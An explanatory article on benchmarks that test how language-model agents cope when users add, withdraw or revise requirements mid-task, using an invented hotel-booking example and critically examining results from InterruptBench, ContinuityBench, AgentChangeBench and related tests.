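# Changing an AI agent's instructions mid-task: tests with simulated users

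## Agent runs, simulated users and the kinds of mid-task change

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, carries out a task by using tools. It can search a website, query a database, edit files or make a booking, and it continues step by step until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit. Researchers test agents on tasks whose right answers they know. In most of these tests, the user states the request once, at the start. In a newer group of tests, most of them from 2025 and 2026, the user adds a requirement, corrects a mistake, withdraws a condition or asks for something else while the agent is working. A second program, also built on a language model, usually plays the user.

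### What happens in an agent run

An agent run is one attempt at a task, from the request to the point where the agent stops. The agent reads the request and forms a plan, which it may write out or show only in its choice of first step. It then issues a tool call, a short structured instruction that ordinary software executes, such as a hotel search for a given city and night. The software returns a result, which is added to the text the language model reads, and the model chooses the next call. Some calls only read data, while others write it, as when a booking adds a record to a database or a cancellation alters that record. The environment is the system in which the agent acts, such as a website, database or code repository, and its state is its contents at a given moment.

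After the last step, a checker decides whether the run succeeded. The checker may be code or a judge, often another language model. Tests differ in what they check. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), ToolSandbox, whose tools change a shared state, checks for milestones along the way and for forbidden events. AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps by writing programs, automatically checks the final state to see whether the task was finished and whether the agent made changes that nobody asked for.

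Most agent tests keep the request fixed for the whole run. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Users Change Their Mind* that most benchmarks for web agents assume a fixed intent and an uninterrupted run, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *DynaRev*. A fixed request makes results easier to check, because there is only one target to compare them with. If users can change their minds, the test builder has to work out which of their wishes still apply at the end. But tests with fixed requests leave out the ordinary case in which people see partial results and notice errors, remember something they forgot to mention, or decide they want something else.

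### The simulated user

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is the template for tests with a simulated user. Yao, Shinn and colleagues objected that existing tests gave the agent all the information upfront. In their test, the agent works in customer service for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks), and GPT-4 plays the customer. GPT-4 works from a written brief that the agent never sees, and it sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The agent has to find out in conversation what the customer wants, look up the records, follow a written company policy and make the right changes in the database.

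In one brief, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whatever saves her the most money, but she wants to hear the amount for both. To succeed, the agent must return the bottle, make no other change to the database, and state the two amounts in its replies. The score is 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated one and the replies contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. The conversation can otherwise take any course.

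Checking the final database only works if the brief allows exactly one outcome. If the brief left out the customer's preferred payment method, the simulated user might pick one card in the first run and another in the second, and the databases would differ even though the agent made no mistake. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote a brief, ran an agent on it, read the transcript, tightened the wording and repeated the process. For the shop, they ran every task more than 40 times and examined those with few or no successes. They concede that a full score does not guarantee that the agent followed policy, since it can process a return without asking the customer to confirm it and still leave the database correct. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) nonetheless used τ-bench as its testbed because it was well known and widely adopted.

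A customer in τ-bench may say halfway through that she also wants to cancel another flight. The request looks new to the agent, but it was in her brief from the start and the annotated outcome already covers it, so her wishes have not changed. A mid-task change alters what the user wants, or the instructions the agent has received, after the run has begun, either through a message or through a shift that the user does not announce. When the user adds a request, the two cases are hard to tell apart and the difference hardly matters for the agent, but it matters a great deal when the new message makes an earlier one wrong.

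### One hotel search and three follow-ups

*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses an agent that is looking for a hotel and has already searched, filtered by location and filtered by rating. To see what each follow-up should lead to, suppose the request was "book me the cheapest hotel in the centre with at least four stars" and the city has five hotels (the names and figures are invented).

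| Hotel | Location | Stars | Price | Guest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | centre | 4 | 140 | 7.9 |
| Birch | centre | 3 | 95 | 8.6 |
| Cedar | airport | 4 | 120 | 8.1 |
| Dune | airport | 3 | 80 | 7.4 |
| Elm | centre | 5 | 230 | 9.0 |

The search returns all five. The location filter leaves Alder, Birch and Elm, and the rating filter leaves Alder and Elm. The agent still has to sort by price and book. Without another message, the run should end with a reservation at the Alder for 140, but the user now sends one.

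If the message is "also check the reviews", everything done so far remains good. The correct end state is the same reservation at the Alder, and the agent's reply must now report its guest score, 7.9. (As worded, the message is loose. A test builder would have to settle whether the user wants to read the score or wants a hotel with a good one.)

If the message is "never mind the stars", the Birch becomes eligible again, and at 95 it is the cheapest hotel in the centre. An agent that only sorts its existing list, which leaves out the Birch, will wrongly book the Alder, even though its earlier steps were correct when it took them.

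If the message is "I'd rather be near the airport", the correct end state is a reservation at the Cedar for 120, because the user hasn't dropped the four-star requirement. An agent that ignores the message books the Alder, and one that drops the rating along with the old location books the Dune. A checker that looks only at the final reservation can therefore distinguish the correct response from both errors. Chowdhury uses the example to examine which of the three finished steps the agent can keep after each message.

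### Changes as edits to a set of requirements

The three messages are an addition, a retraction and a revision. An addition brings in a requirement and leaves the existing ones alone, a retraction withdraws one, and a revision puts a new requirement in the place of an old one. Chowdhury defines them on the set of the user's constraints: an addition makes the set larger, a retraction makes it smaller, and a revision swaps one member. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, the paper behind the IntentFlux test, give the same idea as three operations on a set G of goals:

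- Add(g) turns G into G ∪ {g}, the old set with g included.
- Delete(g) turns G into G ∖ {g}, the old set without g.
- Replace(g, g′) turns G into (G ∖ {g}) ∪ {g′}, the old set with g taken out and g′ put in.

Suppose the hotel user sends all three messages, one after another. Each edit applies to the set that the previous one left behind.

| Message | Edit | Requirements in force | Correct result |
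|---|---|---|---|
| the request | none | centre; four stars or more; cheapest | Alder, 140 |
| "also check the reviews" | Add(report guest score) | centre; four stars or more; cheapest; report guest score | Alder, 140, score 7.9 |
| "never mind the stars" | Delete(four stars or more) | centre; cheapest; report guest score | Birch, 95, score 8.6 |
| "I'd rather be near the airport" | Replace(centre, airport) | airport; cheapest; report guest score | Dune, 80, score 7.4 |

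The last row shows the current intent, the full set of requirements in force after all changes so far. The central location and the four stars are now superseded instructions. They remain word for word in the conversation, and the agent still reads them at every step, but it no longer has to follow them. The Dune was the wrong booking when the airport message came alone and is now the right one, so the right booking for the same message depends on what came before it.

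The order of edits also matters. If a user starts with the centre, changes to the airport, and then settles on the railway station, the edits are Replace(centre, airport) and then Replace(airport, station). Applied in that order, they leave only the station in the set. In the reverse order, there is no airport to remove, so the first edit just adds the station alongside the centre. The second edit then replaces the centre with the airport, and the user appears to want both the station and the airport. Applying only half of a revision causes a similar problem. An agent that adds the new location without removing the old one searches for a hotel that is both in the centre and at the airport, which doesn't exist.

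### Corrections, contradictions, switches and stops

Real messages come in more varieties than these three, though most reduce to the same edits.

Corrected information is a message such as "sorry, there are three of us, not two". The user wants the same thing as before but misstated a fact in the first message. This formally counts as a Replace, and Zou and colleagues define revision in their test, InterruptBench, as a mistaken request that the user then fixes. But correcting one fact can affect more of the task than a change of preference. A third guest changes the room size needed, probably the price, and possibly which hotels qualify.

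A contradictory follow-up conflicts with something the user said earlier without making clear which instruction takes priority. For example, a user asks for a hotel near the airport, then says it must be within walking distance of the old town. If the agent treats the second message as an Add, no hotel fits. If it treats it as a Replace, it is guessing that the airport no longer matters, when the user may have misjudged the distance. The set notation cannot settle this because the message does not determine which edit it is, so an agent could reasonably ask. Such messages cause problems for tests that need one right answer. In DynaRev, Zhang and colleagues instruct the model that reviews their tasks to flag requirements that cannot hold together unless a later instruction explicitly replaces the earlier one. A test that includes contradictions on purpose needs either a stated rule, such as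 that the latest message wins, or a simulated user who can answer questions.

A switch of goal replaces the object of the task, as in "forget the hotel, find me a night train home". New requirements replace those for the hotel, though a budget or a date may carry over. The DynaRev paper separates core constraints, which define the object of the task (such as the product category or destination), from preference constraints (such as colour, price range or rating). It allows replacements only among the preferences, so its test does not cover a switch of goal. The line between the two kinds of constraint is not sharp. Changing the hotel's location from the city centre to the airport seems a matter of preference, changing the city seems closer to a new task, and a requirement like "within an hour of the conference" could go either way.

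In a plain stop ("leave it, don't book anything"), the user withdraws the whole task. A stop is better understood as replacing every requirement with a single one, to make no further changes. If the requirements were simply deleted, any outcome would satisfy the user's request, including a booking. If the message arrives before the booking, the database should stay as it is. If it arrives afterwards, whether the agent should undo the booking depends on what the user meant. In one task in SWE-Shift, a test of coding agents, the cancellation arrives after the outside effect has taken place, so the agent has to compensate for it.

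DynaRev adds conditional changes, which the three basic operations do not cover by themselves. The hotel user might say, "I still prefer the centre, but if the cheapest one there costs more than 50 above the cheapest near the airport, the airport is fine." This is a Replace with a condition attached, so the agent must check the prices in the environment to see whether it applies. The user still wants four stars, so the comparison is between the Alder at 140 and the Cedar at 120. The gap is only 20, so the condition fails and the Alder remains correct. An agent that books the Cedar because the user said "the airport is fine" has not compared the prices.

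The kind of edit is separate from how it reaches the agent. The user may interrupt the agent while it is acting, or wait until it has finished its turn and replied. The user may also say nothing and leave the agent to discover the change.

### How a test keeps the right answer known

When a test changes an agent's instructions mid-task, its builder has to know the correct final result. Builders usually take an existing task with a known answer and a working checker, then write a first request that differs from it and one or more later messages that correct the difference. For InterruptBench, Zou and colleagues did this with 165 web tasks whose answers people had verified. They had a language model leave out a detail (for an addition), insert a plausible error (for a revision) or add an unnecessary condition (for a retraction), and write the follow-up that corrects the request. They then reviewed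 every message by hand.

In the solved hotel task, the correct answer is the Alder, the cheapest central hotel with at least four stars. For an addition, the user first asks for the cheapest central hotel, which would be the Birch, and then adds that it needs four stars. For a revision, the user first asks for a hotel at the airport, which would lead to the Cedar, and then says that was a mistake and it should be in the centre. For a retraction, the user first insists on a guest score of at least 8.5, which leaves only the Elm, and later says the score doesn't matter. All three runs should end at the Alder, so the old checker can score them unchanged.

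The first request and the later messages must together specify the original task, and small losses of wording can change it. One example that Zhang and colleagues give the reviewing model for DynaRev is a museum task about objects dated "entirely" to 2000 BCE or earlier. The rewritten messages say only "dated 2000 BCE or earlier". An object with an estimated date between 2100 and 1900 BCE fails the original requirement but arguably meets the rewritten one, so the reviewing model must reject the sequence.

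Each change must also alter the correct result. Suppose the solved task is to book the cheapest hotel near the airport with at least four stars, and the answer is the Cedar. If the builder holds back the location, the first request is "the cheapest hotel with at least four stars" and the follow-up is "near the airport, please". But the Cedar, at 120, is already the cheapest four-star hotel in the city, ahead of the Alder at 140, so an agent that ignores the follow-up books the same hotel as one that reads it carefully. The run doesn't test how an agent handles a mid-task change, and a benchmark full of such tasks would make inattentive agents look adaptable. Holding back the star rating instead fixes this, because the first request then leads to the Dune and only the follow-up leads to the Cedar.

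Builders can check in several ways that a mid-task message matters to the result. IntentFlux keeps a withdrawn condition only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, applies a similar check to the steps of a solution. It builds telephone-support tasks from small faults and their remedies, and a program verifies that the problem stays unsolved until every remedy is in place. Reading the messages over, as in InterruptBench, is less reliable. In InterruptBench's addition tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached the correct final result in 22 of 165 runs in which it never received the follow-up message. Some of these may be lucky guesses, and in others the message may have been unnecessary. Tests should therefore include runs without the message, although the count alone does not separate the two explanations.

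Finally, the agent must still be able to finish the task correctly after the change. If the hotel user asks for five stars near the airport and no such hotel exists, the run is useless unless the checker accepts a report saying so. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, call the two requirements relevance and recoverability, and test for both before they admit a task. A continuation that ignores the change must pass the old checks and fail the new ones. A proper recovery must pass the new checks, and so must a second recovery that behaves differently. The second recovery tests for a common fault, a checker that accepts only the route the builder had in mind.

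Unlike the tests that work backwards, DynaRev uses replacements that lead away from the source task. Its builders therefore have to rewrite the list of requirements that the checker uses, and one edit can affect several of them. In one example, the user wants the cheapest refurbished blue tablet with 256 GB of storage and then asks for 512 GB. Changing the storage requirement is not enough, because another requirement still mentions the cheapest model "with 256GB". A language model goes through the list to find such leftovers. The change of mind is more natural because the user ends up wanting something new, but the right answer depends on a rewriting step that can go wrong.

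Vague wording is a danger for both methods. In another DynaRev example, a user first wants the top-rated hotel in Manhattan for four guests, then changes the requirement to "5-star reviews". That might mean an average score of 5.0 or at least one five-star review, and the two readings lead to different hotels. The reviewing model is supposed to reject this task because either reading is reasonable, but the checker would mark one of them as a failure.

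### Changed wishes and broken surroundings

Many other tests introduce environment faults, such as a search tool returning an error, a file changing or a page showing old prices. The user's request stays the same through these faults, so a user who wanted a particular hotel still wants it. In a mid-task change, the user asks for something different, even though the website works and its prices are correct.

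## Interrupting a run that is under way

So far, the hotel user's new instruction has arrived at a convenient moment, after the search and before the booking. In practice, the software around the agent controls when a message typed during the work reaches the language model. A turn, the work between a user's message and the agent's reply, can include dozens of tool calls.

### Queueing, steering and stopping

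A language model reads new text only when the surrounding software sends it the conversation and requests the next step. A message typed during a tool call therefore waits until the call ends, unless the software cancels the call. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a guide for developers building on its Copilot coding agent, describes two ways to deliver such a message. With steering, the software adds the message to the current turn, before the next request to the model. With queueing, the default, it holds the message until the turn ends and then starts a new turn with it. If a steering message arrives too late for the current turn, the software moves it to the front of the queue.

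Other developers offer the same choice with different defaults. The coding service Replit steers by default, according to its *Steer or queue follow-up messages*. Kiro's *Queue steering* describes a steer mode in which the agent picks up the message at the next safe point, without interrupting an action in progress, and receives several waiting messages as one. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typing a correction and pressing Enter steers the agent, although the screen shows the message as queued. The model reads it when the running tool calls finish, before its next step.

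The user can also stop the turn. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for a new instruction. If messages are already queued, they go to the model at once. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes a key combination that sends the queued messages immediately and, where possible, moves the running command to the background. In that case, the model reads the new instruction while a command it issued under the old one is still running.

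Suppose the hotel user's message, "I'd rather be near the airport", arrives while the rating filter is running or later, during the booking call.

| Delivery | Message arrives during the rating filter | Message arrives during the booking call |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing | The agent books the Alder, then reads the message | The agent books the Alder, then reads the message |
| Steering | The agent reads the message before it books | The agent books the Alder, then reads the message |
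| Stopping | Nothing is booked | The Alder may or may not be booked |

The last entry is uncertain because cancelling a call on the user's side does not recall a request that the hotel's server has already received. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can undo those edits, but Anthropic notes that snapshots cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of tests for agents that hold spoken conversations, describes a similar problem. When a caller cuts in, the agent may fall silent while an action it has already started goes ahead. The agent may also have generated more speech than the caller heard, so one system in the survey, Voice-Light, counts only the audio it played as the history of the conversation.

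GitHub recommends queueing a message that gives the agent a further task, and steering when the agent is making a mistake or needs more context for its current task. An added instruction can call for either. "Also check the reviews" could wait until the hotel agent has booked the Alder, but "it needs free cancellation" would have to reach the agent before it books. For a large change of direction, GitHub suggests considering whether to stop the agent and start a new turn. It also warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse.

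### How often users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Newer users let the agent work without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Anthropic infers that experienced users stop checking every step in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong. It also allows for other explanations, such as experienced users taking on harder tasks that need more human input.

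Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason, and only 5% changed the requirements mid-task. The largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections, which also alter what the agent was told. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. (The published list omits smaller groups, so the shares do not add up to 100%.) If the 5% also held for experienced users, they would interrupt to change the requirements in fewer than one turn in 200. The figures come from a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming.

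The median turn in Claude Code lasts around 45 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, giving users who watch the agent work more time to notice an error or think of something else to ask for.

### InterruptBench step by step

InterruptBench, which Zou and colleagues published in April 2026, inserts the message at a controlled point in the run. Its 165 tasks come from WebArena-Lite and take place on self-hosted sites: a forum, a code repository, a shop, the shop's content management system and a map. An agent can make up to 30 calls to its language model per task. Code then checks the answer's text, the address of the page the agent reached, or the state of the site.

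The procedure for one task has four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes the altered first request and the follow-up message that corrects it.
2. The agent carries out the altered request without interruption, and the software counts its actions.
3. The software replays that run from the beginning, action by action, and halts at 60% of its length.
4. It inserts the follow-up message, and the agent continues from there with its history and the website as they stand.

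In the hotel example, the altered request might be for the cheapest central hotel, with the star rating held back. The agent takes ten actions and books the Birch. The replay stops after the sixth action, when the agent has a list of central hotels but has not booked one. The software then adds "it needs at least four stars", and the agent should now book the Alder.

Zou and colleagues set the interruption point as a proportion of each model's own first run, because a fixed point, say after action six, would fall near the start of a long task and after the end of a short one. A model that takes a detour therefore receives the message after more actions than one that goes straight to the goal, and possibly on a less helpful page. When two models differ in their final score, some of the difference may come from where each model was when the message arrived.

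The replay also has to bring the website back to the same state. *SecondChance* (2026), which tests how agents recover from their own errors, restores a saved state directly after an error, and the software checks tool outputs, database values and checksums before the agent may act. It replays finished continuations in a separate operation, and these replays can diverge, for example when a command depends on the network. Zou and colleagues mention no comparable check, although self-hosted sites make such divergence less likely.

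InterruptBench tests steering. The message always arrives between two actions, so the software never cancels a call, and the agent never has to find out whether an action went through.

### The control run and the success curve

Each interrupted run has a control run on the same task. In the control run, the agent receives the altered first request but never gets the follow-up message. It works until it stops, and the checker scores the result against the final intent. In the hotel example, the control agent books the Birch, which is correct for the request it received, but fails because the final intent is the Alder. Zou and colleagues treat the success rate of the control runs as a lower bound, since it shows how often an agent succeeds without the update.

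To see how quickly agents adapt, they count actions from the moment the message arrives. Let tᵢ be the number of actions that run i needs after the message to reach the correct result, and let N be the number of runs. The success rate within k actions is

SR(k) = (number of runs with tᵢ ≤ k) / N.

A run that never succeeds has no finite tᵢ, so it counts in N but never in the numerator. In an invented example with five runs, run A succeeds two actions after the message, runs B and C after four, and run D after eleven, while run E never succeeds.

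| k | Runs that have succeeded | SR(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0% |
| 2 | A | 20% |
| 4 | A, B, C | 60% |
| 10 | A, B, C | 60% |
| 11 | A, B, C, D | 80% |
| 30 | A, B, C, D | 80% |

The curve can only rise or stay level. Its final height is the ordinary success rate, and an early rise means agents finished soon after the message. If one of the five control runs also reached the right result, the control curve would end at 20%, and the message would have raised success by 60 percentage points.

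The curves rose steeply until about ten actions after the message and then flattened. For additions, Opus 4.5 reached about 50% by the tenth action and 55% by the thirtieth. Zou and colleagues conclude that most adaptation happens in the first few actions. But the runs were short. In the addition tasks, each of the six models averaged between 10 and 15 actions per run, so an agent interrupted at 60% typically had four to six actions left. The flattening near ten actions partly reflects the length of the tasks, and it is weak evidence about agents that work for hundreds of steps, which is the kind of run the paper uses to introduce its subject.

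### Results by model and kind of change

The experiment covered six models from 2025. The percentages below are calculated from the case counts in the paper. Each cell shows the success rate of the interrupted runs, followed by that of the control runs.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 / 13 | 54 / 2 | 52 / 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 / 13 | 41 / 4 | 39 / 26 |
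| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 / 8 | 37 / 5 | 38 / 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 / 12 | 26 / 2 | 30 / 16 |
| Qwen3 | 27 / 8 | 26 / 1 | 28 / 20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 / 8 | 18 / 2 | 19 / 13 |

(For revisions and retractions, the appendix captions swap the labels of two outcome groups. Taken literally, they would mean that the update ruined 86 of Opus's 165 revision runs, which contradicts the paper's own curves. The table uses the definitions in the main text.)

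Success in the control runs differs sharply by kind of change. With a revision, the first request contains an error, such as the wrong date or product, and an agent that never receives the correction almost always delivers the wrong thing. With a retraction, the first request contains an unnecessary condition, and an agent that satisfies or overlooks it may still reach the right answer, as Opus did in 30% of its control runs for retractions. The message therefore added 52 points to Opus's success for revisions, 42 for additions and only 21 for retractions. The smaller gain for retractions doesn't show that they are the hardest kind of change to follow, since they also left the least room for improvement.

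In the interrupted runs, by contrast, each model's success rates for the three kinds of change are within five points of each other. Haiku scored 38% when it had to add a detail, 37% when it had to correct one and 38% when it had to drop one. If one kind of change were much harder for agents to handle, the gap should be larger. The similar scores suggest that much of the limit on success comes from the difficulty of the web tasks themselves.

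A second reference run, in which the agent received the complete request at the start, could have tested this. Its success rate would show what the agent can achieve on these tasks without interruption, and the shortfall of the interrupted runs would measure the effect of learning a requirement late. Zou and colleagues report no such run, so their results show how much agents gain from the message but not how much they lose by receiving it at 60% instead of at the beginning. The paper's conclusion that handling interruptions remains "a persistent bottleneck" needs that comparison to support it.

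### Paired outcomes and their cost

Each interrupted run has a control run on the same task, so every task falls into one of four groups. The counts for Opus and additions were as follows.

| | Interrupted run succeeds | Interrupted run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Control run succeeds | 21 | 1 |
| Control run fails | 70 | 73 |

The control runs succeeded in 22 of the 165 cases and the interrupted runs in 91, with both succeeding in 21. The 70 tasks that only the interrupted agent solved are the clearest evidence that it used the message. In one task only the control run succeeded, so the message may have spoiled the interrupted run, though a single case could equally be chance. The 73 tasks that both runs failed are harder to interpret, because the interrupted agent could have ignored the follow-up or understood it but been unable to operate the site.

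The message had little effect on the number of actions but a larger one on the amount of text the models wrote. With additions, Opus wrote 1,773 tokens (words or pieces of words) per interrupted run, against 1,635 in the control runs, and took one fewer action. Haiku's output rose from 3,896 tokens to 5,595 with no change in the number of actions. The 99 tasks that Haiku failed both with and without the message account for 93% of its net increase in output. Sonnet took about 22 more actions and wrote about 8,600 more tokens on each of four tasks that it solved without the message but failed with it. Those four, out of 165 tasks, account for almost a third of its net increase.

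On the 52 tasks that Haiku solved only with the message, it used 2.3 fewer actions and about 330 more tokens than in the control runs. Zou and colleagues report an overhead of 6.67 actions and 1,808 tokens for these tasks in their text, but their table gives those figures for the three tasks that Haiku solved only without the message. The contrast they draw between weaker models, which need extra actions and tokens to recover, and stronger ones, which do not, is therefore smaller than the text suggests.

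For revisions and retractions, interrupted runs often took fewer actions than control runs. Opus's average fell from 16 actions to 12 with revisions and from 20 to 12 with retractions. This is probably because the control agent keeps pursuing a mistaken or overly strict request, while the message gives the interrupted agent a task it can finish.

When both runs succeeded, their costs were nearly equal, which Zou and colleagues take as a sign that agents reuse their earlier progress instead of starting again. These tasks are poor evidence for that claim. The agent solved them without the message, so they are the tasks where the message mattered least. Examining the agents' steps would be a better test of whether they keep the right parts of their finished work.

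### Several messages, and earlier or later ones

In another experiment, agents received up to three messages of mixed kinds. Opus succeeded in 5% of runs with no message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. The 21% is lower than the 55% it reached after a single message in the addition tasks, apparently because the first request in this experiment contains several gaps or errors and one message repairs only some of them. The experiment therefore mostly measures how success grows as the agent learns more of the task.

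Only the runs with three messages are comparable with the single-message runs, because the agent receives all the information in both. Opus solved 42% of tasks with three messages and between 52% and 55% with one. DeepSeek solved 21% with three and between 26% and 30% with one. Sonnet and Haiku did about as well with three messages as with one. Handling several corrections may itself be harder for some models, but the first requests in the three-message runs also differ more from the original tasks, which could cause the same drop.

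Zou and colleagues describe DeepSeek's slight decline from two messages to three as a failure mode in which later updates interfere with earlier ones. Its success rate fell from 21.21% to 20.61%, which on 165 tasks is a difference of one task, from 35 successes to 34.

In the appendix on position, Zou and colleagues send the message 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through the first run. Opus did worst with the earliest message, at 47%, and reached between 55% and 57% at the later points. As the message came later, Sonnet drifted from 47% to about 42% and Haiku fell from 44% to 24%. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models have trouble with late messages because they keep relying on outdated assumptions, while larger ones can repair a run that is already well advanced.

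Much of that conclusion depends on figures that look like copying errors. Haiku and DeepSeek have identical results, to the last decimal, on all five sites for messages at 40%, 60% and 80%. That is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since the two models differ clearly at 20%. The rows probably belong to DeepSeek, because they put Haiku at 28% for a message at 60%, while the main results put it at 37% or 38% for every kind of change. Mistral and Qwen also have identical results at 80%. Without the doubtful entries, the main evidence that weaker models do worse when messages arrive late is DeepSeek's decline from 30% to 24%, or ten tasks out of 165, and Qwen's decline from 32% with the earliest message to 27% with a message at 60%, or seven tasks. Huang and colleagues also vary the point of interruption, for coding agents, in SWE-Shift.

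It is also unclear which Qwen3 model the experiment used. The description of the experiment names Qwen3-Coder-480B, a programming model, while the tables name Qwen3-235B, a general model about half the size.

### Messages that only add information

Zou and colleagues describe their interruptions as informational. The messages supply something the agent needs without resetting the agent or the website, and they are not supposed to invalidate earlier progress. They most resemble the largest group of interruptions in Anthropic's figures, in which users supply missing context or corrections. The test is less informative about users who want something new after the agent has already acted on the old request.

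Even an informational message can make finished steps wrong. In a task on the map site, the user first asked for walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh without naming a starting point, and the agent chose the city's downtown. The follow-up said that the journey should start at Randyland. This only added to the user's request, but the agent had to revise the starting field because it already contained the agent's guess. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old origin in place and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the origin and recalculated the route before answering. When a request leaves a gap, the agent often has to fill it to proceed, and a later addition can then conflict with the agent's choice even though it agrees with everything the user wrote.

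In InterruptBench, Opus wrote each user message before the run, and the message arrives at 60% whatever the agent is doing by then. A person who saw the hotel agent heading for the Birch might write "no, that one only has three stars", while the prepared message just states the requirement. The simulated user also does not correct misunderstandings or answer questions. However, every model receives the same words, so differences between models cannot come from a more helpful simulated user. In *SecondChance*, by contrast, the simulated user responds to what the agent does after the restored point, and the software never reuses old replies. AgentChangeBench also puts the change of goal into a conversation with the user. A smaller concern with InterruptBench is that Opus, which has the best scores among the tested agents, may find its own phrasing easier to follow. The manual review covered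 whether each message was necessary and could not rule this out.

### Being stopped without a new instruction

A stop can harm a run even when the user wants exactly the same thing as before. InterruptBench cannot measure this, because its agents keep their full history and work on without a break. *ContinuityBench* (2026) isolates it. The framework takes an existing agent test and first lets the agent finish the task undisturbed. In a second run, it breaks off the work at a chosen point and has an agent resume the half-finished task from the current state of the environment. The request and the source test's own checker stay the same. (Another framework of that name, by Pandey (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, concerns switching between model providers.)

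The experiment varies what the resuming agent learns about the earlier work. At level h0, it receives no prior context. At h1, it gets a structured summary, and at h2, it gets the summary and the complete history of actions. Suppose the hotel agent stops after filtering by rating. At h0, the resuming agent would see the website as the first agent left it, but no account of the earlier steps. At h1, it might read in the summary that the search is complete, that the Alder and the Elm remain, and that the next step is to sort by price. At h2, it would also get a list of every search and filter call.

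The tests ran GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on τ-bench, AppWorld and the command-line benchmark TerminalBench. Stopping and resuming reduced the average success rate from 41.7% to 28.0%, even though the user's goal had not changed. The resumed agents lost track of conversations, wasted effort on recovery, or were influenced too strongly by the richer context.

The summary alone did better than the summary with full history in 11 of 18 combinations of test, model and type of interruption. This is weak evidence for shorter handoffs, because if the two were equally good and the combinations were independent, the summary alone would still come out ahead in at least 11 of 18 about 24% of the time. The result does count against the assumption that more history always helps. It also matters in practice, because Claude Code automatically replaces a conversation that grows too long with a summary, and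 Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost.

InterruptBench and *ContinuityBench* seem to disagree on whether interruptions help or harm because their control runs differ. Opus rose from 22 successes to 91 in InterruptBench, where the control agent has an incomplete or mistaken request, so a message that completes or corrects it is almost certain to help. The resumed agents in *ContinuityBench* lost almost 14 points, but there the control agent has the right request and runs without a break, so an interruption can only hurt.

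Voice tests partly combine the two concerns. In *IHBench* (2026), a simulated caller interrupts the agent as it works through a fixed sequence of stages, such as confirming the caller's identity, verifying the account, processing the request and confirming the changes. The test checks whether the agent then returns to the right stage, and stopping promptly is not enough. According to *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, models with private weights recovered more reliably in IHBench than models with openly available weights.

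When a Claude Code user presses Esc halfway through a command and types a different instruction, the agent has to find out what the cancelled command did before it can decide which of its earlier steps are still useful for the new request. Neither InterruptBench nor ContinuityBench tests this combination, because InterruptBench leaves out the cancelled command and ContinuityBench leaves out the new instruction.

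## Changed goals and contradictory follow-ups in a conversation

The follow-up messages in InterruptBench complete or correct a single request, so an agent is always right to follow them. Users can also change goals or contradict themselves. A bank customer who has sorted out a blocked card may next want to dispute a charge, and someone planning a business may ask for help with a step that their own earlier figures rule out. Two tests with simulated users cover these cases, and they reward nearly opposite behaviour. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent that turns promptly to the new request, while *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) often rewards one that returns to an earlier question.

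### A list of goals the agent cannot see

AgentChangeBench consists of 315 customer-service tasks: 50 for a bank, 100 for an airline and 165 for an online shop. It runs on the software of τ²-Bench, which also supplied 50 of the airline tasks and 114 of the retail tasks. Rana and colleagues wrote some of the others by hand, had a language model draft the rest in batches of ten, and reviewed each batch. (Their abstract counts 2,835 "task sequences", which matches three runs of every task by three models.)

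Every task has an ordered list of goals, such as authentication, then transactions, then a dispute. The simulated user works through the list, which the agent never sees. The user moves on after four turns on one goal, after the agent has taken a helpful step towards resolving it, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else. A list of three goals gives two shifts, and some lists have only one goal and so no shift. Only the agent makes tool calls.

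In one banking task, a customer, Taylor Johnson, wants to unlock a card and then dispute an unauthorised charge of $149.99. The agent earns credit for verifying the customer's identity, unlocking the card and guiding the customer through the dispute, and for not transferring the customer to a human when the goal changes.

A shift of this kind adds a task without withdrawing an earlier one. Taylor Johnson still wants the card unlocked after moving on to the dispute. In contrast, if the hotel user says "forget the hotel, find me a night train home", an agent that still books the Alder has made a mistake. AgentChangeBench therefore tests whether an agent takes up a new request, but hardly tests whether it drops an old one. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user often signals the shifts openly, and that they left out conflicting goals and partial returns to an earlier goal.

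The simulated users have five personas, which differ in patience, expertise and how they change the subject. For example, the business traveller adds requests with "while we're at it", and the parent suddenly brings up the children. Task success ranged from 43% with the most difficult persona to 58% with the easiest, but each task has only one persona, so the gap may come from differences between the tasks. The recovery rates by persona are unusable because the text and the table disagree, giving 92% and 76% for the same persona.

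### Counting the turns to recovery

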